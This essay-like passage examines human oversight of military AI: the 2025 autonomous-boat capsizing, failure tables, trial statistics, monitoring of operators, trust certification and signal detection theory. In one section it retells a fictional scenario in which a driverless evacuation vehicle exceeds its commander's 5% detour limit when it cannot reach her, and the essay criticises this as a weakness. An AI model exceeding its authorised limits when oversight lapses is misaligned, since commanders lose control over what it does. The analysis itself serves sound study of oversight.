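According to Manson, the boats were supposed to leave harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one of them a message that released the safety lock on its autonomy mode. That mode then came on and required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the towboat it was tied to. The boat sped off, slowed, sped up again and swerved from side to side until the towboat rolled over. It then turned back towards the captain in the water, for reasons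 that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat into its path, and a third pulled the man out about three minutes after the autonomous boat had begun to move. He was not seriously hurt.

The course of the accident is well established, but its cause is less so. Releasing the lock on the autonomy mode is different from turning the mode on, and Manson writes only that it had "somehow" turned on. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report, cites an unnamed person who attributed this accident and a later one to both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. If that is right, the operator's message was only part of the cause.

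Applying the method to Manson's account gives at least four rows.

| Interaction | What went wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dock operator sends a message to the boat | It released the lock by mistake | A physical button on the boat that blocks such commands |
| Boat shows its mode to people nearby | The mode was not displayed prominently enough | A clear display of the mode |
| Boat detects the towboat | It had to keep its distance from a vessel it was tied to | Software that cannot start autonomy under tow |
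| Towboat captain controls the boat | He had no means of doing so | A stop control on the towboat, or a quick-release line |

Manson reports that the boats got the first two safeguards after the accident. The other two are suggestions that follow from the analysis. They would also help in an accident with a different cause, because the captain could stop the boat without knowing why it started.

The robustness question fits the third row well. The rule to keep 80 metres away is sensible in open water but cannot be followed at the end of a short towline. An analyst could have found this problem without predicting the operator's mistake, by asking what the software would do just outside its intended conditions.

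The other rows expose gaps in the method. The operator's message does not fit the intent lens well, because he made a slip and did not misuse or distrust anything. Ordinary human-factors engineering has long dealt with slips. The captain's problem is a missing interaction. Analysts who list only the arrows in a diagram will overlook it unless they also ask at each step who could stop the machine and how quickly. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the makers quote a range for the GARC at a speed of 22 knots. At that speed an untethered boat covers 80 metres in about seven seconds, so a captain who has to radio the dock is likely to be too late.

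Such a table is also much easier to fill in after the accident. A fair test of the method would be to give several teams of analysts the design and the towing plan, without any hint of what happened, and count how many teams listed each row.

Descriptions of the accident point to opposite remedies. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), which argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, describes a "rogue drone" that escaped human control. Hehir is right that nobody could control the boat for three minutes, but the word "rogue" leaves out the person who released the lock. Manson calls the operator's message a "fat-finger mistake", which doesn't account for a design in which one wrong message could put a man in the water.

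In the later accident, the following month, an uncrewed boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat ran into its side and vaulted over the deck. A button that blocks accidental commands would probably have made no difference. Repairing each failure after it occurs does not address the others in the table.

### Testing with the people who will use it

Each row in a failure table can become a test. If the sergeant's analysts worry that she shares the software's bias about old army trucks, they can show her twenty such trucks with wrong labels and count how many of the labels she accepts.

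Such tests seem uncommon. Many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but the field generally doesn't test whether people do, according to *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a record of a session at the REAIM summit in Seoul. Testers also tend to forget that a person may overrule a machine that was right. Helmer and colleagues conclude that the "system" in a test should include the people whose actions affect its performance. They also note that, as with the sergeant's two programs, a team may do worse with an AI that is 95% reliable than with one that is 90% reliable, and they call measuring this trade-off an open problem.

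When asked what human-centred testing involves, most of the audience agreed that it means testing AI with human operators in the intended conditions, but more people rejected than accepted the statement that it measures human performance with the AI. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, so this may reflect unfamiliarity more than opposition. The two answers are still strange together, because a trial that includes operators but doesn't measure their performance can't show what they contribute.

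Trial participants should resemble the people who will do the job. Engineers who built the software know its weak points, and volunteers may be more motivated than the average sergeant. Most research falls short of this. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited application to real settings.

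The trial's workload should also be realistic. A sergeant who gets one clip at a time in a quiet room may catch nearly every error. The trial should test her at the end of a night shift, with forty labels in the queue, a radio interrupting her and an officer who wants the list immediately. It should also include a day when equipment is missing, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was waiting for its communications gear.

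Testers need to plant errors because natural ones are too rare to measure reliably how often operators catch them. In 300 vehicles, software with a 5% error rate makes about 15 mistakes. If operators caught 11 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 89%. If they caught 73 out of 100, the range would narrow to 64% to 81%. Testers could plant the 100 errors at the normal rate of 5% to avoid making operators unusually suspicious. That would take 2,000 vehicles, or about 33 hours at 60 vehicles an hour, which ten operators could share. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the software really makes, for the reason shown in the assurance case.

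Testers then need to record how the team relies on labels and recovers from errors, as well as the final score. To measure reliance, they should count the wrong labels the team accepts and the correct labels it rejects. To measure recovery, they should record how long the team takes to notice a wrong label after accepting it, how long the team takes to withdraw the label, and how many other people have acted on it by then. A team that initially misses 10% of errors but corrects most of them within five minutes may be safer than one that misses 5% and never discovers the errors it missed. In the harbour, recovery depended on two captains who happened to be nearby and improvised.

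Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe six dimensions of human control from NATO research, which testers could turn into measurements. They cover the degree to which a person is free to choose among the possible actions, can change what the system does, has time to do so, understands the situation, understands the system and can predict its behaviour. The towboat captain could probably see his situation well enough, but he had almost no ability to change it.

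Some of these are easy to test. A tester can freeze the screen and ask the sergeant what is on the road, or show her a new clip and ask her to predict the label. The tester can also ask her what the software does *not* check, which takes a minute.

Helmer and colleagues note that testing usually comes late in development, when changes are difficult. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, tells testers to cover calibrated trust, human-machine teaming and unexpected behaviour early enough to avoid "costly rework". It also says the results should shape both the system and the force's plans for using it. Testers can run a useful test before the software is finished by sending prepared labels to a mock screen and watching what sergeants do with them.

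For the design stage, *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, offers developers a framework based on teaming research, a method for working with users and a set of requirements to adapt. A developer might first find out how sergeants judge a vehicle now, then turn the sergeants' needs into a requirement, such as showing the age of every image, and then test whether sergeants using that display catch more errors.

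Guidance of this kind responds to long-standing complaints about how AI systems are developed. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that AI developers often ignored good practice in designing for people and seldom analysed the setting in which people would use their systems. It also found little guidance on making human-AI teams resilient.

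### What 300 clean trials show

The audience in Seoul asked the speakers not to spend time on mathematics, but a little is unavoidable because it determines how many trials it takes to support a claim.

Suppose a team fails in a share p of all cases. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect or predict another, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want to find the failure rate at which a clean run would be so unlikely, say 5%, that they can reasonably rule out anything higher:

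(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, and after 300 it is 1%. The exact calculation agrees: if the failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 trials without a failure would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. To support the claim that operators accept wrong labels for no more than 1% of vehicles, testers would therefore need about 300 vehicles in a row without an accepted error.

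Even a team that meets the claim can easily fail this test. A team with a true failure rate of 0.9% would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 7% of the time, and a team with a rate of 0.1% would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. If a team fails once, the testers can still support the same claim with about 473 trials in total, provided it doesn't fail again. They should decide in advance whether to extend the test this way, because testers who keep adding trials until the results look good will approve teams that don't meet the claim.

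Helmer and colleagues expect at best "tens of test participants" for most systems. A test in which thirty sergeants each judge one vehicle can show at best that the failure rate is below about 10%. Giving each sergeant ten vehicles would produce 300 trials, but trials with the same sergeant would not be independent.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that one crew in twenty has learned a bad habit that makes it fail every time, and the other nineteen never fail. The true failure rate is then 5%. If testers pick ten crews at random and run 30 trials with each, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has the habit. The testers would then see 300 clean trials and report a rate below 1%. With 300 different crews and one trial each, the chance of missing the problem would be about one in five million. Real crews differ less sharply, but whenever they differ, adding crews improves the estimate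 more than adding trials with the same crews.

Learning also makes the calculation less reliable. By the fifth planted error of the same type, a sergeant knows what to look for, so the later trials partly test her memory of the earlier ones. After six quiet months in service, however, she may check less carefully than she did in the trial, when she knew she was being tested.

The 300 trials used version 4 of the software, so they support a claim about version 5 only if someone can argue that the update does not affect how operators read, trust or correct the labels. A faster processor might meet that condition, but a new colour for uncertain labels would not, even if the underlying model were identical. Without that argument, 30 trials of version 5 without a failure put the bound back at about 10%.

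Repeating the full test is sometimes practical. At a minute per vehicle, 300 trials take five hours. If each trial is a battle plan that takes an hour to review, 300 trials take 300 hours, and an army that updates its software every two weeks will not repeat them after every update. It could also use the failure table to limit new trials to the interactions that the update changed.

Trials with people can't measure very rare failures. In 2003, Patriot shot down friendly aircraft at a rate of one in 20,500, and showing that a failure rate is below that would take about 61,000 trials without a failure. Helmer and colleagues would like to use simulation for such problems but say that nobody can yet do so in a validated way. When failures are this rare and serious, a physical barrier is often better than an estimate of how often they happen. If the button on the boat reliably blocks wrong messages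 from dock operators, the Navy doesn't need to know how often they send them.

### Watching the team in service

Monitoring in service covers crews doing their actual work, and many more cases than any trial. A headquarters that labels 2,000 vehicles a day produces more cases in a week than most tests do in a year. But nobody knows the right answer in each case, at least not straight away.

Logs can reveal that operators are accepting wrong labels. Operators cannot catch more errors than the number of labels they reject. If e is the software's error rate and R is the share of labels that operators reject, the share of all labels that are both wrong and accepted is at least e − R.

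The sergeant's less accurate program has an error rate of 10%, and she normally rejects 7.9% of its labels. Suppose that after three months she rejects only 2%. Even if all those rejections are right, she is now accepting wrong labels for at least 8% of vehicles, compared with 3% before. Her commander can work this out without checking any vehicles. But the calculation depends on the software's error rate, e. If an update had cut it to 2%, the same fall in rejections might be good news. The people who monitor the software and the people who monitor its operators therefore need to share their figures. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, but do not say what should count as unusual.

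A high rejection rate proves much less, because the sergeant may be rejecting the wrong labels. To find out, someone has to check a sample independently, perhaps with a second drone pass. Suppose an analyst checks 300 accepted labels each month and normally finds three that are wrong. If the headquarters investigates whenever she finds nine or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation less than once in 200 months. If the true error rate triples, the check will detect the change in the first month slightly more than half the time. At ten minutes per label, the check takes 50 hours a month, which a headquarters at war may not be able to spare.

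Another option is to mix old footage with known answers into the normal queue. This directly measures the share of wrong labels that operators catch and keeps them alert, but the software has to remove the planted labels before they reach the planners. Commanders should also avoid turning the results into quotas, because a sergeant who has to reject 8% of labels will do so whether or not they are wrong.

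Some failures don't appear in the logs, so someone has to report them. Boardman and McNeish list ways to report mistakes and loss of control among the conditions for human control. They also call for a new assessment when separate systems become part of a larger one, which applies to a boat from one company running software from another. Manson writes that after the capsizing, rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons.

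The Navy has since used a GARC in a live-fire exercise for the first time, during the sinking of the former USS Peleliu off Hawaii in July 2026. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the division responsible, told The Wall Street Journal that sailors had adapted the boat, which was designed for a limited set of tasks, so that it can also escort ships and gather intelligence, according to Military Times. Michael Boardman argued in Seoul that systems must be tested again whenever their context of use changes, quickly and in the theatre of operations if necessary. For the GARC, that would mean redrawing the diagram for escort duty, with a lane for a warship's crew in place of the towboat captain's.

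## Assuring the soldier's side of the team

By redrawing that diagram, the Navy would learn what the warship's crew has to do, but it would still need to find out whether the crew can do it, and whether they will still do it after a month in which the boats have performed perfectly. After pilots qualify, air forces keep testing them on this throughout their careers. A 2024 framework by Zena Assaad and colleagues for assuring the humans in human-machine teams ties trust to risk.

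### Tying trust to risk

*Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* (Assaad, 2024) explains the thinking behind a risk-based approach. The policy brief summarises a workshop with people from Australian defence, industry and universities. It defines trust as confidence that a system will work reliably in its intended use. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, and too little leads to under-reliance.

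Assaad treats trust, like safety, as a standard of operation. The operating force has to maintain safety through procedures and limits, because an engineer can't install it in a drone as he would a camera. Machines cannot trust anyone, so measures to adjust trust have to address people. The law already requires evidence that safety-critical systems are safe, but it requires nothing similar for trust. Regulators generally ask for more where the risk is greater, and Assaad suggests regulating trust in the same way.

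The brief describes this only as a promising route and gives no procedure or trial. Its firm recommendations are preparatory steps: agreeing on what trust means in each setting, listing what each type of system can and cannot do, teaching people those limits, and designing with users.

It also describes a way to make progress without new laws. Car safety ratings in Australia and New Zealand are voluntary, but manufacturers compete for them. A defence ministry could similarly publish how many errors trained crews catch with each supplier's product. That would reward the supplier of the sergeant's less accurate software, because she could see its mistakes.

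Nobody can inspect an operator's confidence in a system. Assaad points out in *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?* that trust is subjective and that people experience it differently. Two operators who give a system the same trust score out of ten may rely on it quite differently, so an assessor has to look at which of its outputs they accept and reject.

### An operator with several drones

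The Australian Army's hyper-teaming project teams soldiers with groups of air and ground robots, mainly for surveillance. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, from the Army's research centre, describes how the robots search for targets together and report to people, who set the priorities for movement and surveillance. Suppose a corporal in such a unit supervises four drones searching a valley for vehicles.

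To apply the risk-based approach to her, an assessor could begin with the harm that too much or too little trust would do in each of her tasks. The commander then sets L, the largest share of all outputs that may be both wrong and accepted. In the formula for team failures that share is e(1 − c), where e is the software's error rate and c is the share of errors the operator catches. To stay within the limit, she needs

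c ≥ 1 − L/e

If the drones' software is wrong 5% of the time, some invented limits would give these requirements:

| Task | Harm from too much trust | Harm from too little trust | Limit (L) | Errors she must catch (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving search routes | Part of the valley goes unsearched | She plans by hand and falls behind | 2% | 60% |
| Reporting vehicles | Headquarters plans around false reports | Headquarters misses a convoy | 1% | 80% |
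| Nominating a vehicle for attack | Civilians may die | A missile launcher escapes | 0.1% | 98% |

She also needs a limit on the correct outputs she rejects, or she could pass by rejecting everything.

The 98% figure is informative because hardly anyone could catch that share of errors. Further training is unlikely to get a tired corporal to that level, so her commander would have to find better software, add another check or withhold permission to nominate targets. If she catches 90% of errors and a second reviewer catches 80% of what she misses, together they catch 98%. But two people looking at the same blurred image tend to make the same mistake, so the reviewer would need another source of information.

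Her certificate should also state how many drones she can supervise. Suppose each drone raises an alert every two minutes on average, at random moments, and she needs 20 seconds to check one. With four drones, she is busy two-thirds of the time, and an alert waits about 20 seconds before she turns to it. With five, the average wait is 50 seconds. With six, the alerts take up all her time and the backlog keeps growing. An army that certified her on four drones would have no evidence of how well she supervises six.

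Losing one of four drones may barely reduce the number of alerts, because the remaining three take over its area in what the Army's article calls a self-healing swarm. The article also warns that one fault can spread and worsen in a team whose members depend on each other. It advises planners to identify which information is critical to safety and how someone will check it, though checking takes time. A test of the corporal should therefore include a drone that drops out and another that keeps sending an old position.

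Other people and systems also affect an operator's results. The European Defence Agency's scenario about an armed drone includes the operator's teammates in the field, her commanding officers and a separate AI that supports her decisions. If those teammates stop telling her what they see from the ground, she will catch fewer errors, even though her own skill hasn't changed.

### Humans as handlers

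The risk-based approach sets a standard for the corporal but doesn't specify how she would reach it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes training her the way the army trains combat dog handlers. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, and the dog may disobey, but she knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks that soldiers should get to know opaque AI systems in the same way, and that calling soldiers "users" encourages them to treat such a system like a hammer.

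Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word "trust" for four different qualities. Two of them, being reliable and capable, concern performance, and the other two, being sincere and ethical, concern morals. A drone that reliably hits vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians would score well on performance and badly on morals. Trust also depends on the mission, as a regular army unit might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would find useless and alarming.

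The proposal follows a system through its life:

| Stage | What the handler does | What the corporal might do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Benefits from explanations, but does not depend on them | Ask for the age of each image on the screen |
| Training | Learns what data the AI uses and tries to trick or break it | Hide trucks under nets and see which ones the drones miss |
| Deployment | Judges whether using the AI is lawful and safe, and stops it if not | Refuse to search a crowded market |
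| Repair | Helps technicians find faults and has a say in retraining | Report that the drones confuse tractors with launchers at dusk |

The training stage is the most original part. Armies usually think about teaming only once they have a finished product, when the operator has already missed the period in which the system made most of its mistakes. If the corporal has spent a week fooling the drones with nets, she has a more specific reason to look twice at a wooded hillside than a general warning that AI can be wrong.

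Wood calls the account of these stages a sketch, and it has no examination, pass mark or rule on how long a pair should stay together. An army could supply these by issuing the corporal's licence for a particular version of the software and requiring her to train again with each major update. To test Wood's main claim, examiners could show handlers fifty new situations, ask in which ones the drones will fail, and compare their answers with those of operators who had only read the manual. If the handlers did no better, their training would have given them confidence but little ability to predict failures.

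Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and takes this as a sign that trust comes from familiarity. But Wood adds in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animal will do. A weapon operator who trusted a system in this way would be over-relying on it, and keeping her with the same system for years could make the problem worse.

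The "gut feelings" that Wood wants handlers to use under time pressure also need feedback. A dog handler usually finds out within minutes whether the dog was right, but the corporal may never learn who was in the truck. Where an army stops assessing the damage from its strikes, as the Israeli army reportedly did for junior targets, officers get little feedback beyond the absence of complaints.

### Where the comparison with dogs fails

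Several of the differences come from Wood, who wants to keep only the helpful parts of the analogy. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, but an AI may run on hundreds of connected drones, so the same fault can appear in all of them at once. The fault may come from poisoned training data or enemy jamming that no handler could sense. A single error can therefore signal a wider failure, so the corporal should report it even if it did no harm.

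Soldiers' attachment to robots causes a different problem, because armies buy robots partly so that they can lose them instead of soldiers. Wood recalls a bomb-disposal soldier who wept when he brought in a broken robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Wood suggests pairing the soldier with software that can be loaded into whatever vehicle is available, so that the soldier can lose the vehicle but keep the partner. He expects each new generation of soldiers to struggle with the balance between bonding and detachment.

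Software updates may weaken the analogy more. A dog changes little over a weekend, but in that time engineers can replace the drones' software with a version that has different weaknesses. The soldier's intuitions would then be out of date, and she might follow them more confidently than a novice would. To keep her paired with the drones, the army would have to delay updates or retrain her after each one, and either could put it at a disadvantage in a war.

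Another problem is that thousands of operators may use copies of one model, and they can't all help to train it. A few could take part and pass on what they learned, or every operator could spend some days trying to make the finished system fail. The second option seems the most useful idea to take from the proposal, since it needs no theory about what an AI is and few more resources than a military exercise.

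### Command instead of control

Unlike a dog handler, who stays close to the dog, the corporal may lose contact with her drones when an enemy jams the radio. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from this situation. They argue that meaningful human control suits military robots badly because it requires a person to be able to watch and intervene, which takes a working link and gives up some of the machine's speed. They would replace control with command, in which the commander states the purpose, the limits and the result she wants, and the machine works out how to achieve it.

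The 2026 version of "meaningful human command" adapts mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and let them choose the method. A machine could even split its task and delegate the parts to other machines. Kate Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for something slightly different, a set of instructions written in advance and inspired by those that patients leave for their doctors.

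Hepworth and colleagues assess which principles of mission command a machine can meet. Mutual trust is impossible, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. Shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. Hepworth and colleagues consider machines well suited to accepting risk because machines can quantify it. This is too generous, since calculating a risk is different from deciding it is worth taking.

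In a fictional story that illustrates the idea, a commander assigns a driverless vehicle to evacuate a badly wounded soldier whom helicopters cannot reach. The vehicle offers three routes, and she picks the partly covered one. She orders it to put concealment before speed and to notify her, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to notify her, but the message fails and it takes the detour anyway. She approves the detour when she eventually learns of it.

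Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, such as a good sergeant would show. On a one-hour journey the overrun is trivial, about four minutes instead of three. But the story shows a weakness in the proposal, because the order did not cover a lost link, and the vehicle exceeded the limit when nobody could enforce it. The same reasoning might have led it to accept a 40% detour past an enemy position. She could have prevented this by adding a sentence such as "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%, and beyond that return to the medic."

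An army can assess how well officers write such orders. Examiners could give twenty officers the same evacuation scenario, run each order through a simulator with the radio cut off, and count how often the vehicle did something its commander had not meant to allow. Hepworth and colleagues call for realistic training with machines so that commanders learn the machines' limits, and for designers to work closely with soldiers. In the story, the vehicle's software has been through months of training and certification, but the commander's preparation gets much less attention.

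Their contrast with control is also sharper than it needs to be. They define control as having enough insight, time and means to intervene, which doesn't require steering the machine. A commander who sets limits, receives reports and can change the order has much of that. Annett and Giordano's plan to write a commander's intent into the software has much the same structure, and it also depends on somebody foreseeing what might go wrong.

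Hepworth and colleagues also warn that greater autonomy will encourage soldiers to see personalities in machines. They imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The platoon thinks the vehicle is fond of him, but a programming quirk makes it favour the most familiar beacon. Wood wants handlers to regard the AI as a partner even though it isn't an agent, and seeing it that way would make this mistake easier. For the corporal, a written list of what the drones may do without asking is probably safer than a sense of partnership, though she would need hands-on training to write a good one.

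### What forces require and what they do

Armed forces have promised more on this than they have shown. Under American policy, people who work with military AI should have "an appropriate understanding" of it, but Wood notes that the policy does not discuss how they would acquire that understanding. JSP 936 made training compulsory before the British Ministry of Defence had competency profiles for AI jobs.

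Doctrine is further along, at least formally. NATO has adopted mission command as its philosophy, and Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States endorse it. But Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing that Western forces practise it in considerably different ways. If British and American officers interpret the same intent differently, a machine trained on one army's orders could surprise the other's commanders. The doctrine was also written for human subordinates, and the 2026 paper is an attempt to extend it.

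Permissions are the least developed part. None of the British, American or Australian rules ties what an operator may approve to how many of the machine's errors she has caught. The corporal could miss half the false reports in an exercise and keep the same authority, provided she had completed the course.

Australia's hyper-teaming project is still in preparation. The Army expects the robots to speed up surveillance and cover more ground, and the article about them focuses on technical safety and leaves trust to be treated separately. In the United States, CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research summary from the Naval Postgraduate School, states that current assurance methods, including the military's standard for system safety, are inadequate for teams with advanced autonomy. It adds that commanders who remain responsible for a system's behaviour will avoid even a very capable system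 if they have no reason to trust it. The forces therefore have a practical reason to clarify who is responsible for what, apart from any concern for the operator.

Military dog handlers already train with their dogs and accompany them through nearly every phase of a deployment. No force has shown that it does the equivalent for AI across a whole unit, though experiments such as DASH have come closest.

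### Does certification shift the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Certifying soldiers could make this worse. After an accident, an army could argue that because a corporal had passed her tests, the failure must be hers.

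This objection applies especially to Wood's proposal, because it makes the handler responsible for what the AI does. That closes the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody answers for an autonomous machine's actions, but it may hold the wrong person responsible. A dog handler knew the dog and chose to remove the muzzle, whereas the corporal did not choose the training data and has no way of knowing if an enemy has corrupted it.

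Wood can reply that handlers get power along with responsibility, since they may refuse to use the system and have a say in its retraining. This is a fair answer when handlers could have seen the danger. It's less convincing for a corporal whose captain wants the valley searched by noon, because a right to refuse protects her only if refusing does not end her career.

Hepworth and colleagues argue instead that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, and they would hold the whole unit accountable rather than one operator. This avoids making the operator a scapegoat, and it matches what happened with Patriot, whose crews acted as the Army had trained them. The risk is that if the whole unit is responsible, each member can say that somebody else made the decision that mattered.

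The better reply is that certification produces evidence that can protect the soldier. If an army certifies the corporal to report vehicles at the 80% standard, it has accepted in writing that she will miss one error in five. When she misses one, she may have done as well as the army expected, and the officer who approved the standard has to explain why it was good enough. Without the figure, an inquiry would see only a wrong report with her name on it. The conditions of her certification can also be evidence in her favour, for example if she was certified for four drones and her commander gave her six.

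This works only if the certificate also binds the operator's superiors. It should name the officer who sets the number of drones and the hours, and the operator should be able to obtain the trial results to defend herself. She should still answer for things within her control, such as skipping a check she had time to make. Under these conditions, assurance protects operators more than it endangers them. The cheapest certificate to issue, which records only her training and signature, would confirm Elish's fear.

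### Monitoring soldiers

Somebody has to keep watching the corporal to know whether she still meets the standard. The software can log what she accepts and how long she takes. Cameras could follow her eyes, and a wristband could record her pulse to estimate stress or fatigue. Soldiers may reasonably object that this is intrusive, but they can't easily refuse, since a superior officer's request for consent is close to an order.

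Monitoring can also distort the behavior it measures, as a quota for rejections would. An operator whose superiors track her eyes can look at each image for the required two seconds while thinking about something else. If she expects trouble for admitting that she is tired, she will stop admitting it.

Defenders can answer that armed forces already test soldiers' fitness, eyesight and marksmanship, and that someone who helps to choose targets should expect checks on her work. The civilians in the valley also have a stronger interest in those checks than she has in an unrecorded shift. This justifies checking her decisions, but not monitoring her pulse. A planted error tests directly whether she catches mistakes, whereas stress is at best an indirect sign that she will miss them, and some people work well under it.

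Readings of a soldier's state are also less informative than they seem. Suppose a wristband detects 90% of dangerously tired operators and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and that operators are dangerously tired on one shift in ten. In 100 shifts, it would flag nine tired operators and nine fit ones, so half of those a commander sent home because of an alarm would be fit to work. The commander could learn nearly as much from the duty roster, which shows who has been awake for twenty hours.

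The objection therefore counts strongly against monitoring mental states in routine service, but much less against sampling decisions. Measuring pulse or eye movements may still be worthwhile in trials with volunteers, to learn how many drones a person can handle before her attention fails. In service, a headquarters could pool the results of planted errors by shift and use them to set workloads. Pooling can hide one operator who accepts everything, so an instructor would also need to see individual results. He should use these for retraining and keep them out of promotion files, and he would need enough planted errors to judge anyone fairly.

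Even this arrangement depends on how commanders respond to poor results. If the pooled results show that the night shift misses twice as many errors as the day shift, the remedy is probably more operators or fewer drones, and the corporal cannot make either change.

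## Why discord can be reduced but not removed

With more operators or fewer drones, the night shift would catch more errors but still miss some. A strong version of the thesis is that this will always be true, so an armed force can reduce the discord between its soldiers and their AI but never remove it. Discord took quite different forms in the accidents and strikes described so far.

| Case | Who or what was wrong | Did anyone notice in time? | What shaped the behaviour | Remedy tried or recommended |
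|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, while the altitude data was right | No | An F-14 label, a gunfight and large screens without altitude | Altitude on the large screens; new orders for aircraft from Iran |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's classification | No | Training to trust the system, and about a minute to decide | IFF checks, retraining and new displays |
| Lavender, from 2023 | About one name in ten, by the officers' account | The army knew the rate, but not which names | Pressure for targets, and a check only of the target's sex | None reported |
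| Harbour test, 2025 | A dock operator and, reportedly, the boat's software | Yes, but the captain could not stop the boat | A mistaken message, and no stop control on the towboat | A physical button to block commands; a clearer display of the mode |
| Minab, 2026 | The target database | An analyst in 2019, but not the planners | An old record, haste and a reported belief that Maven checked for old data | Reportedly, new tools to recheck intelligence |

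These cases give a skewed picture because inquiries follow disasters, and there is usually nothing to investigate when a soldier spots a bad output and rejects it.

### Why oversight needs disagreement

One exception occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report a confirmed attack. He refused because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes him telling the BBC 30 years later that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night."

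When the AI is wrong, a soldier either objects or accepts something she did not intend, and both are discord. Accepting every output does not remove discord, because she then catches no errors. Discord disappears only if the AI is never wrong and she never doubts it without cause.

Because this follows from the definitions, no experiment could refute it, but it also establishes little. One mismatch in ten million labels would make it true. The objection doesn't have to come from the operator, since a second analyst or an independent sensor could raise it.

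*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) calls human oversight a "notorious centerpiece" of ethical guidelines and legislation on AI. Oversight depends on people who will sometimes object, so a commander who discourages objections loses its protection. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on shared models reduces the variety of thinking that lets people see what the models miss. Officers who all learned from the same program might rarely disagree with it, even when it was wrong.

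Petrov was right, but an officer inclined to reject alarms might also have rejected a real one.

### The trade-off between missed errors and false alarms

Signal detection theory quantifies this problem. Suppose the sergeant feels some degree of suspicion about every label. Wrong labels make her more suspicious on average, but some of them look fine, and some correct ones look odd. If her suspicion follows one bell curve for correct labels and another of equal width for wrong labels, her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this measure for people working with automated classifiers, and *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses it for a person working with an autonomous weapon.

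The sergeant rejects any label that makes her more suspicious than some threshold, t, measured in standard deviations from the centre of the curve for correct labels. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the share of correct labels she rejects (r) and the share of errors she catches (c) are:

r = 1 − Φ(t)

c = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

Suppose the software produces 1,000 labels, 50 of them wrong, and her sensitivity is 1.5. If she wrongly rejects 5% of the correct labels, t is 1.645, which is 0.145 above the centre of the curve for wrong labels. She therefore catches 44% of the wrong labels, or 22 of the 50.

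| Correct labels she rejects | Number out of 950 | Errors caught out of 50, d′ = 1.5 | Errors caught out of 50, d′ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10 | 10 | 28 |
| 5% | About 48 | 22 | 40 |
| 20% | 190 | 37 | 48 |

Telling her to be more careful moves her down the table. She catches more errors, but only by discarding more good labels.

How far down she should go depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the two kinds are equally bad, she should stop where she catches about 6 errors and rejects about 3 correct labels, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. If accepting a wrong label is a hundred times worse than rejecting a correct one, she should continue until she catches 48 errors and rejects about 600 correct labels, at which point the software saves her very little work.

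Better information improves the trade-off. Suppose she gets a second source, such as an infrared image, with a sensitivity of 2 and mistakes unrelated to hers. If she combines them perfectly, her sensitivity rises to √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. At the same 5% rate of wrongful rejection, she now catches 40 errors instead of 22, but ten still get through. In this model some errors always get through, because the tails of two bell curves overlap however far apart their centres are.

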